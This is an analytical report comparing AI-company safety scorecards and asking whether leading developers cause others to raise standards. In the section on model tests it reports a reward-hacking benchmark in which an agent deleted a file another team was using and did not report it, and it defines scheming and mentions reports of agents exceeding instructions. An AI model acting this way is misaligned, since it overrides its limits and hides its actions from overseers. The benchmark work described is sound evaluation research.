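SaferAI's scores depend on what companies promise, not on whether they keep their promises, and a poor promise can still satisfy a criterion. For example, a company could earn a high score for setting clear thresholds for dangerous abilities, but set them so high that a model becomes dangerous before reaching them. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire auditors with little expertise. Checking for such problems would require internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

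A company's score also depends on which document SaferAI rates. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, but SaferAI continued to score the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework's definition of large-scale harm includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. That is more specific than a reference to severe harm, and could have raised Anthropic's score for defining its risk tolerance above 25%. The figures closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, so they are more likely to come from legislation than from a competitor's framework.

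SB 53 could also change how well the scores reflect conduct. The law lets California fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks. Fines should encourage companies to keep their promises, but they also give companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A company that made its framework vaguer in response would lose points even if it kept the same precautions.

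## Whether the scorecards agree with one another

A trend is more credible if several independent scorecards show it. FLI's index shows the leaders pulling further ahead of the other companies since 2024, while SaferAI's ratings have barely changed since July 2025. The smaller scorecards mostly confirm which companies lead and that even the leaders score low. They are much less useful for judging trends, because few of them have graded the same companies twice by the same method.

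### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch as a personal project. He listed actions that companies could take to prevent a catastrophe, then scored public information on what each company was doing. The scores on AI Lab Watch for the five largest Western developers on 13 July 2025 were:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
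| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
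| Weighted total | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% |

Scheming means a model pretends to share its developer's goals while undermining safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means protecting model files even from the world's most capable hackers. No company scored above 8% in either category, and the two together make up a third of the total score. Meta earned about 85% of its total from safety research ($0.14 \times 28 = 3.9$ of 4.6 points).

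Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgement calls. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. He had also redone the content from scratch, so comparing it with his earlier scorecard would show little about the companies.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. He gave no reason in his notice but said he might return or hand the site over to someone else. The last version differed only slightly from July's. For example, Anthropic's score for boosting research rose from 68% to 70%, and Google DeepMind's fell from 56% to 52%.

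### Commitments to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

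These scores are well above SaferAI's median of 18%, but the two scorecards measure different things. A company can keep a broadly worded promise without meeting SaferAI's criteria, which are based on the standards of the nuclear and aviation industries. Even by this looser measure, companies averaged only 17% for securing model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and 11 scored zero. AI Lab Watch also gave low marks for security, although Stein-Perlman set a much higher bar.

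### Tests of models instead of documents

The agent-behaviour tracker reported in December 2026 is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good result without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

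| Developer | Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little. Grok 4.7's rate is far outside that range. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, which broadly matches the two companies' positions in FLI's index and SaferAI's ratings.

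Google DeepMind is harder to place because its two models in the table are 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between OpenAI's best model and xAI's Grok 4.7. A scorecard based on model tests can therefore rank a company high or low depending on which of its models represents it. The choice of test also matters. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

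In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models' safeguards by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but that testers could reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses. Like SaferAI's peer ceiling, this implies that the weaker companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

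Another index appeared on 1 December 2026, the day Gray Swan launched its tracker. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with one of its own to measure whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. A model that refused almost everything might do well in FAR.AI's test but would do badly in this one.

### How similar the rankings are

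Three scorecards cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at roughly the same time.

| Company | FLI, December 2025 | SaferAI, twelve-company assessment | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) | 3% (5th) |
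| Meta | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |

The rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. If $d_i$ is the difference between company $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of companies, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Google DeepMind's and xAI's ranks each differ by one place between FLI and SaferAI, and Meta's differs by two. The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is $1-36/120 = 0.70$. The correlation is also 0.70 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and it is 0.80 between FLI and AI Lab Watch.

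With only five companies, these figures are weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orderings, 14 would match FLI's at least as well as SaferAI's does, so a random ordering would agree this closely about 12% of the time. Apart from Meta, FLI and SaferAI put the companies in the same order. In FLI's index, Meta was only 0.07 points behind xAI. If the two had swapped places, as they did in July 2026, the correlation with SaferAI would have been 0.90.

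Anthropic leads all three scorecards and is also first among these five companies in Stanford's 2025 transparency index. But OpenAI came first on the White House commitments and in the reward-hacking test. xAI is last or second to last on all three scorecards.

The scorecards also agree that the leading companies fall well short. Anthropic had the highest score on each, but those scores were only a C+, 34% and 27%. All three scorecards found companies poorly prepared for future models that might escape human control. FLI gave no company more than a D for existential safety in December 2025, and AI Lab Watch gave none more than 8% for preventing scheming. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks describe open research questions where they should specify safeguards against loss of control.

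### Scope, measurement and weighting

Corporate sustainability ratings pose a similar problem, since a company can do well with one agency and badly with another. In *Aggregate Confusion*, a 2022 study of six rating agencies, Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon found correlations between agencies' scores of 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

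- Scope: the agencies consider different subjects. This explained 38% of the disagreement.
- Measurement: they judge the same subject differently. This explained 56%.
- Weighting: they give the same subject different importance. This explained 6%.

Those correlations compare scores, not ranks. The same calculation gives correlations of 0.72, 0.83 and 0.96 among the three AI scorecards. The AI scorecards therefore seem to agree more than the sustainability ratings do, but five companies are too few to be confident of this. They are also too few to calculate how much each source contributes to the disagreement, though the largest disagreements can be examined one at a time.

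The scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because they cover different things. SaferAI scores the two almost equally, with Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21% (20% in the version that Stelling and colleagues quote). About 70% of Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch comes from two categories, risk assessment and safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for such work unless the company's safety framework commits to it. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta for describing specific scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. Google DeepMind loses marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

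Different weights could not explain this disagreement. Google DeepMind beats Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so it would stay ahead under any weighting. On SaferAI's four dimensions, Google DeepMind's largest lead over Meta is seven points, in risk treatment. Even if SaferAI gave that dimension all the weight, the gap would be less than half of AI Lab Watch's.

FLI and SaferAI disagree about safety frameworks even though they assess nearly the same things. FLI's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators, yet in December 2025 they gave both Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, while SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework at 34% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. The difference within FLI's C+ grade was small. Anthropic scored 2.65 in that domain and a C+ begins at 2.3, so Google DeepMind was at most 0.35 points behind.

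Weighting may explain part of this, because FLI lets reviewers decide how much each indicator matters. In SaferAI's scores, governance accounts for 9.5 of the 14 points between the two companies, and they are almost level on risk identification and risk analysis. FLI grades governance again in a separate domain, so some reviewers may have given it little weight when they graded frameworks.

Meta's framework shows more clearly that the scorecards measure different things. SaferAI scored it slightly above Google DeepMind's, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave it a D+ and Google DeepMind's a C+. FLI noted that Meta was the only company to base its thresholds on outcomes, which SaferAI also rewards. But it criticised Meta for setting the trigger for safeguards too high and leaving it unclear who makes decisions. Because SaferAI does not judge strictness, a precise but lax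 threshold can score well with SaferAI and badly with FLI.

Reviewers' general opinion of Meta may also have influenced their grades. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that a rating agency with a favourable overall view of a company tended to score it higher in individual categories. FLI's reviewers are more exposed to this because they give one grade to a whole domain, while SaferAI's researchers have to justify 65 separate scores.

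Weighting matters more for the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind 3.6 points ahead, largely because of its research and planning. OpenAI does much better at sharing information on risks, but that category has a weight of only 8%. If it swapped weights with risk assessment, Google DeepMind's lead would shrink to 0.6 points.

### Shared evidence and people

Agreement between scorecards is less informative if they rely on the same evidence, and these scorecards draw on one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's analysis in its safety-frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of research papers in its existential-safety domain. It also uses safety benchmarks from the Stanford centre that publishes the transparency index. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their finding that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

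This borrowing does not explain the similar rankings. Leaving the safety-frameworks domain out of FLI's December 2025 scores does not change the order of the five companies, and the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.70. Leaving out existential safety does not change the order either, so the correlation with AI Lab Watch is still 0.80.

The larger problem is that all three scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that documents its work thoroughly will tend to do well on all of them, whether or not its models are safer. Results from Gray Swan and FAR.AI are a useful check because outsiders ran the tests. They support the high positions of OpenAI and Anthropic and the low position of xAI, but are mixed for Google DeepMind.

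Some people have also worked on more than one scorecard. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the White House study and Stanford's transparency index. Jessica Newman and Stuart Russell, who graded companies for FLI in December 2025, both work at the University of California, Berkeley, where the April 2026 risk-management assessment originated. That doesn't show that they influenced the assessment, but people in the same small field are likely to share ideas of good practice.

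Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it tests. Faisal reports that the company funds its own public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant because OpenAI's models take the top places in Gray Swan's evaluations. FAR.AI's test also favoured OpenAI, so OpenAI's good results do not depend on Gray Swan alone.

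### Disagreement about direction

The scorecards' trends conflict most clearly on openness. Between December 2024 and December 2025, FLI's information-sharing grades rose sharply for Anthropic and OpenAI and by a full letter for Google DeepMind. Stanford's transparency scores for all three companies fell between May 2024 and December 2025. Both results could be right, because a company can become more open about how a model should behave while disclosing less about how it built the model. FLI gives credit for publishing system prompts and descriptions of intended behaviour, while about a third of Stanford's indicators concern training data, computing power and other resources.

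FLI and SaferAI are easier to compare in the second half of 2025, when both graded the same five companies twice with mostly stable criteria.

| | FLI, July 2025 | FLI, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, twelve-company assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.76 | 1.87 | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Spread | 0.58 | 0.63 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

The average scores on FLI's and SaferAI's scorecards moved slightly in opposite directions, and the spread grew slightly on both, so neither shows upward convergence in this period. The scorecards agree more about individual companies than about the averages. Google DeepMind and OpenAI gained most on FLI's and were the only two whose scores did not fall on SaferAI's, while xAI had the worst change on both. But SaferAI's scores changed by at most two points, and scoring errors could easily produce changes that small.

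The other scorecards cover too little time to settle the question. AI Lab Watch's last two versions are only about two months apart, and the White House study and the Berkeley assessment each describe a single period. Gray Swan's tracker is new, but its method could eventually show a trend more reliably than document reviews can, because researchers can run the same test on old and new models. In its first results, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. A similar fall at the companies with the worst rates would be evidence that their models' behavior was catching up, whatever the companies had published.

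## Why a shared trend does not show that the leaders caused it

The scorecards give little sign of lasting upward convergence. Even if future editions showed scores rising everywhere and the companies at the bottom catching up, supporters of the race to the top would still have to show norm-setting, meaning that one developer's practice caused others to adopt it. Scores could rise in the same way if every developer ignored the leader and responded separately to a common shock, such as a new law.

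### Three explanations for similar behaviour

Economists call this difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three reasons why members of a group might behave alike:

- Endogenous interactions: members respond to what the others do. A pupil studies harder because her classmates do, or a developer starts testing for bioweapons risks because a competitor does.
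- Contextual interactions: members respond to what the others are like. A pupil's results might depend on her classmates' family backgrounds, and a developer might act more cautiously because its competitors are large companies with many lawyers.
- Correlated effects: members do not influence one another, but they have similar characteristics or face the same environment. Pupils share a teacher. AI developers hire from the same small pool of safety researchers and have to obey many of the same laws.

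Only endogenous interactions fit the race-to-the-top claim. Manski illustrates why the difference matters with a school that tutors some of its pupils. If pupils respond to one another's achievement, the tutoring also helps those who did not receive it, whose progress in turn helps the tutored pupils. Correlated effects do not spread the benefit in this way. Similarly, persuading Anthropic to adopt a stricter test would raise standards elsewhere only if other developers respond to what Anthropic does.

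The reflection problem is named after a comparison with a mirror. Someone who sees a person and their reflection move together, but does not know how mirrors work, cannot tell which causes the other to move. Similarly, when a group's average and its members' behaviour change together, an observer cannot tell whether the average influences the members, because the average is made up of their behaviour.

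Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, works this out for a linear model. In a simplified version, each company's score rises by an outside push $x$ plus a fraction $\beta$ of the average rise $\bar y$. The average rise is then

$$\bar y = x + \beta \bar y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar y = \frac{x}{1-\beta}$$

A ten-point rise in the average score could come from a ten-point push with no influence between companies ($\beta = 0$). A five-point push with $\beta = 0.5$ or a two-point push with $\beta = 0.8$ would produce the same rise.

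It is also unclear which companies watch which. DeepSeek may pay more attention to Alibaba than to Anthropic. Manski shows that researchers cannot work this out from behaviour alone. If a researcher guesses the groups and fits a line relating members' scores to their group's average, the slope is always one, even if the guess is wrong, because the average is calculated from those same scores.

### One leader and its followers

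Timing might seem to solve the problem, because a leader moves first and its followers move later. The simplest model of this gives follower $i$ in edition $t$ the score

$$s_{i,t} = a_i + c_t + \beta L_{t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

The company effect $a_i$ is whatever keeps a company's score high or low in every edition. The period effect $c_t$ is whatever moves all the followers' scores in one edition, including new laws and changes to the scorecard. $L_{t-1}$ is the leader's score in the previous edition, and $\beta$ is now the number of points a follower gains for each point the leader had. $e_{i,t}$ is noise.

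$L_{t-1}$ has no $i$ in its subscript, because there is only one leader and its previous score is the same number for every follower. The scores therefore reveal only the sum

$$k_t = c_t + \beta L_{t-1}$$

The model predicts exactly the same scores if $\beta$ changes to any other value $\beta'$ and the period effect changes from $c_t$ to $c_t + (\beta-\beta')L_{t-1}$. Data on more followers would make the estimate of $k_t$ more precise but would not help separate it into $c_t$ and $\beta L_{t-1}$. More editions would not help either, because each adds another unknown period effect.

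In the Future of Life Institute's index, for example, Anthropic is the leader and the other five companies in the fixed group are the followers. Anthropic's score rose by 0.51 points between December 2024 and July 2025, and the followers' average rose by 0.20 points between July and December 2025.

| Assumed value of $\beta$ | Followers' gain due to Anthropic | Change due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
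| 0 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| 0.4 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.51 | −0.31 |

All three rows fit the scores equally well. In the bottom row, Anthropic's influence was large but something else lowered the followers' scores. In the next edition the followers' average fell by 0.13 points, although Anthropic's previous score had risen by 0.03. This does not rule out $\beta = 0.4$, since a slightly stricter panel could have lowered every follower's score by 0.14 points.

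Manski notes that a delay between cause and response can solve the reflection problem, but only if the researcher already knows its length. AI companies might copy a promise within days and an expensive security measure after two years. The problem is also harder in the AI industry than in a study of schools, where researchers can compare many groups. With one industry and one leader, if a model includes a separate, unrestricted effect for each period, those effects can account for all of the leader's influence, even if the delay is known.

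A researcher could get an estimate by assuming that the period effect is zero or follows a straight line. But the estimate would depend on that assumption, which is hard to believe when so much else was affecting the industry.

### Rival causes and their dates

| Date | Event | Why scores might rise without a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Fifteen companies, and later Apple, make voluntary commitments to the White House | All promise similar safety measures |
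| May 2024 | Companies make safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit | Signatories promise to publish safety frameworks |
| July and August 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice, and duties for general-purpose models begin | Signatories must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026 | Large developers must publish frameworks |
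| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| 2025 and 2026 | Families bring wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots | Companies have a financial reason to add safeguards |
| First half of 2026 | Models become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws | Each company has more reason to test and secure its own models |
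| From late August 2026 | News outlets report a series of incidents with AI agents | Companies face pressure to accept outside checks |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Signatories promise internal controls and independent audits |

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the earliest of these promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Later promises and laws leave no period in which the leader's influence can be observed alone. The followers' average rose between the July and December 2025 editions of the safety index, but in the same interval the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and California enacted SB 53.

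The Future of Life Institute itself linked new and fuller safety frameworks at five companies to approaching American and European deadlines. It also reported that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks without human guidance. Any company with a model of similar ability would have had a reason to tighten its security, whatever Anthropic did.

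The same caution applies when standards fall. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military use. All four could have been responding to demand from the same customer, the US military, so the shared change does not show that the first company to move caused the others to follow.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Two recent announcements look at first like a follower copying a leader. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that it would bring in staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

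Both announcements came after the White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both companies could therefore have been carrying out the same pledge, with Anthropic simply acting sooner.

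But the companies had made relevant pledges even earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late August | Reports of AI agents exceeding their instructions begin to appear every week or two |
| Early September | Anthropic pledges to bring in independent evaluators |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to do the same |
| 29 September | Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies sign the White House accord |
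| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its four assessors |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. This is the best evidence of norm-setting in the sequence, because Altman made his promise within days of Anthropic's and before the accord existed. But the agent incidents came before both pledges. Dmytro Syzov (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report that the incidents had increased calls for independent checks, and most of the cases he links to involve OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI had its own reasons to invite outsiders in.

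The evidence that OpenAI imitated Anthropic is weaker for what OpenAI did than for what Altman promised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI also gave outside assessors narrower access than Anthropic did. METR's staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review one set of internal tests. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

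OpenAI may have chosen these narrower terms because the accord, rather than Anthropic's example, set the standard it had to meet. But it may also have followed Anthropic reluctantly and copied as little as it could. OpenAI's silence about the pledge is also ambiguous, because companies rarely like to credit a competitor.

The evaluators may have spread the idea themselves. On the day of the accord, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who test only a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo later became one of OpenAI's assessors, and METR works with both companies. An evaluator that negotiates with several developers can carry terms from one to another even if neither developer studies the other.

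A scorecard might credit both companies for embedded evaluators and record this as convergence. Even at Anthropic, the arrangement has limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

What the other signatories do could help show whether the accord or Anthropic's example mattered more. If the accord was the main cause, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would likely also appoint outside auditors, but on varying terms. If Anthropic's example mattered more, its closest competitors would likely move towards giving auditors employee-like access, which goes beyond the accord's promise as Anthropic describes it.

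### Four ways a practice can spread

Political scientists face a similar problem when many countries adopt the same policy. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments around the world privatised state companies and opened their economies, and the differences between countries shrank. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) starts from the null hypothesis that each government decided independently, so it does not treat this convergence as proof that countries influenced one another. It then describes four mechanisms of influence, each of which should leave different evidence. The table adapts these mechanisms to AI developers.

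| Mechanism | Why a developer adopts a practice | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful body makes refusal costly | Developers that depend most on that body adopt the practice it favours |
| Competition | Customers or investors reward a rival for it | The rival's closest competitors adopt it soon afterwards |
| Learning | Results elsewhere suggest that it works | Adoption follows evidence of success |
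| Emulation | Peers or experts have come to regard it as proper | It spreads through professional networks, whether or not there is evidence that it works |

To establish coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure and how, and show that they wanted the practice. The White House accord is a difficult case. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. A company that expects a law may comply early, so even a voluntary accord can involve some coercion.

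Competition should spread a practice most effectively when customers notice its benefits quickly. Simmons and colleagues point out that a government is unlikely to replace a policy it likes with a rival's if the economic effects take years to appear. By the same reasoning, competition is more likely to spread protection against leaks of customer data than preparation for a rare catastrophe.

Learning from others depends on seeing their results, and people may read those results selectively. Simmons and colleagues describe a study by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang of governments that cut public employment. Governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but largely discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. A developer might similarly notice that a competitor's lighter testing caused no disaster and overlook cases where thorough testing found a problem.

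Emulation can make stated policies more alike without changing conduct. Many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. A developer might similarly publish a safety framework because respectable developers have one, and gain points on a scorecard while its engineers work as before.

More than one mechanism can operate at once, so companies responding to an outside shock may also influence one another. Simmons and colleagues argue that governments facing the same shock still look at how others respond. For example, a law might force every developer to write a safety framework, while the leader's framework influences what the others put in theirs.

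### Research designs that could do better

The leader model fails because every follower has the same exposure to the leader. If some followers are more exposed than others, a researcher can give each one a weight $w_i$ and compare them:

$$s_{i,t} = a_i + c_t + \beta w_i L_{t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

Subtracting one follower's change from another's cancels the period effect and leaves, apart from noise, $\beta$ times the difference in their exposure times the change in the leader's score. Duane Swank used similar reasoning in a study that Simmons and colleagues also describe. After the United States changed its corporate taxes in 1986, countries with similar market economies followed most closely.

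A crude version is possible for the safety index. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind are fully exposed to Anthropic because they compete for the same customers, while Meta, xAI and Z.ai are not exposed at all. In the second half of 2025, the exposed pair gained 0.27 points on average and the others 0.16. Dividing the difference by Anthropic's earlier rise of 0.51 gives $\beta \approx 0.2$. Leaving out Z.ai raises the estimate to about 0.5. A serious study would need more companies and a measure of exposure chosen in advance, such as shared customers or movement of staff. It would also have to check that new laws did not affect the exposed companies more than the others.

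Another design compares how often followers adopt practices the leader has with how often they adopt practices it lacks. Suppose that over two years followers adopt 40% of the practices that they lack and the leader has, but only 25% of those that the leader also lacks. A shock that promotes all practices equally would not produce this 15-point difference, but a shock that favours the leader's practices would, as would a leader that adopts the easiest practices first. Researchers would therefore need to compare practices of similar difficulty and exclude those required by law. SaferAI's separate scores for 65 criteria are detailed enough for such a study, but companies have revised their frameworks too rarely to supply much data.

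Copied text is more direct evidence of influence than a shared trend. Stelling and colleagues publish the passages behind their scores, so a researcher could search successive versions of each framework for unusual phrases and citations. The search would need a dated archive, because companies sometimes replace old versions. Two companies may use the same words because they copied the same law or hired the same adviser. The absence of copied text proves little, since a company can adopt a rival's practice and describe it in its own words.

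Comparing companies under different laws could show how much of a trend the laws explain. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the most developed AI rules, and it scored lowest in the July 2026 index, at 0.33. It had no earlier score, so this result does not show whether the law improved its practices. The EU's rules also apply to American companies that sell their models there, and the European Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence. A better comparison would measure companies before and after a law takes effect, including some that the law does not cover. SB 53 could allow such a comparison because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, though few frontier developers fall below that line.

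Finally, researchers could ask the people who made the decisions. Manski thinks economists distrust such testimony too much, and that progress will require both experiments and direct questions about people's reasons. Experiments would be difficult here because researchers can't randomly assign safety policies to AI developers. Interviews are feasible, but a leader's staff may overstate the leader's influence, and a follower's staff may deny it. The most useful witnesses would be people who took part in the follower's decision, preferably with memos or meeting notes from the time. An interviewer could ask which competitors' policies they had read, what their lawyers required, and what they would have done if the leader had not acted.

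### The case for a leader effect

These difficulties do not rule out the possibility that leaders influence other companies. The first company to adopt a practice has to use its own resources to find out whether it is workable. Others can then see what resources it takes, copy the design and avoid the mistakes. This influence might take years to appear in the scores, and could then coincide with a new law.

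The leader may also have influenced the law. Stelling and colleagues explain that the EU's Code and SB 53 both rely on companies' safety frameworks, which some developers were already writing voluntarily. Lawmakers could turn these working examples into requirements. The leader would then have caused part of the period effect in the model, and a researcher who removed the effect of the laws would also remove some of the leader's influence.

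How much credit Anthropic deserves for the trend depends on what other developers would have done without its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, but both were already writing them in October 2023. Anthropic's example may have led them to publish sooner, or it may have made little difference except to which company published first.

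## Safety frameworks: their spread from 2023 and the retreat from pause commitments

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that a leading developer can raise standards at other companies. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025 eleven more companies had one, and nearly all of the frameworks included some promise to stop developing or releasing a model that the company could not make safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, then dropped the company's commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Rivals can copy weaker commitments as well as stronger ones, so the order in which companies change their frameworks matters in both cases.

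### From one framework to twelve

The design of safety frameworks came from outside the companies. In 2023 the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, was developing a general scheme it called a responsible scaling policy. It advised Anthropic on the first such policy, as Anthropic acknowledged in the document, and published its own outline a week later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
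| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its general proposal |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is developing a Preparedness Framework |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a test version of that framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks |
| Summer 2024 | Naver and Magic publish theirs |
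| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI publish theirs (xAI's is a draft) |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks, including one from NVIDIA |

Half of the twelve frameworks appeared in February 2025 because signatories of the Seoul pledge had promised to publish theirs by the next summit, which took place in Paris that month. They also promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they would keep their models below it. The pledge included its own pause commitment, under which signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep it below that level.

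Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. All 12 companies on METR's list are signatories. By December 2025, eight signatories had not published a framework: six of the original 16 (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Z.ai) and two of the four that joined later (MiniMax and 01.AI).

Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, and that those customers can add the safety controls they need. Mistral had promised in Seoul to write a framework, and its objection may be a reason to write a different kind rather than none.

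DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the pledge, and neither has published a framework. The three Chinese companies that did sign, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not published one either, so the lack of frameworks at DeepSeek and Alibaba is weak evidence that signing made a difference. Chinese companies' reliance on government rules could explain all five cases.

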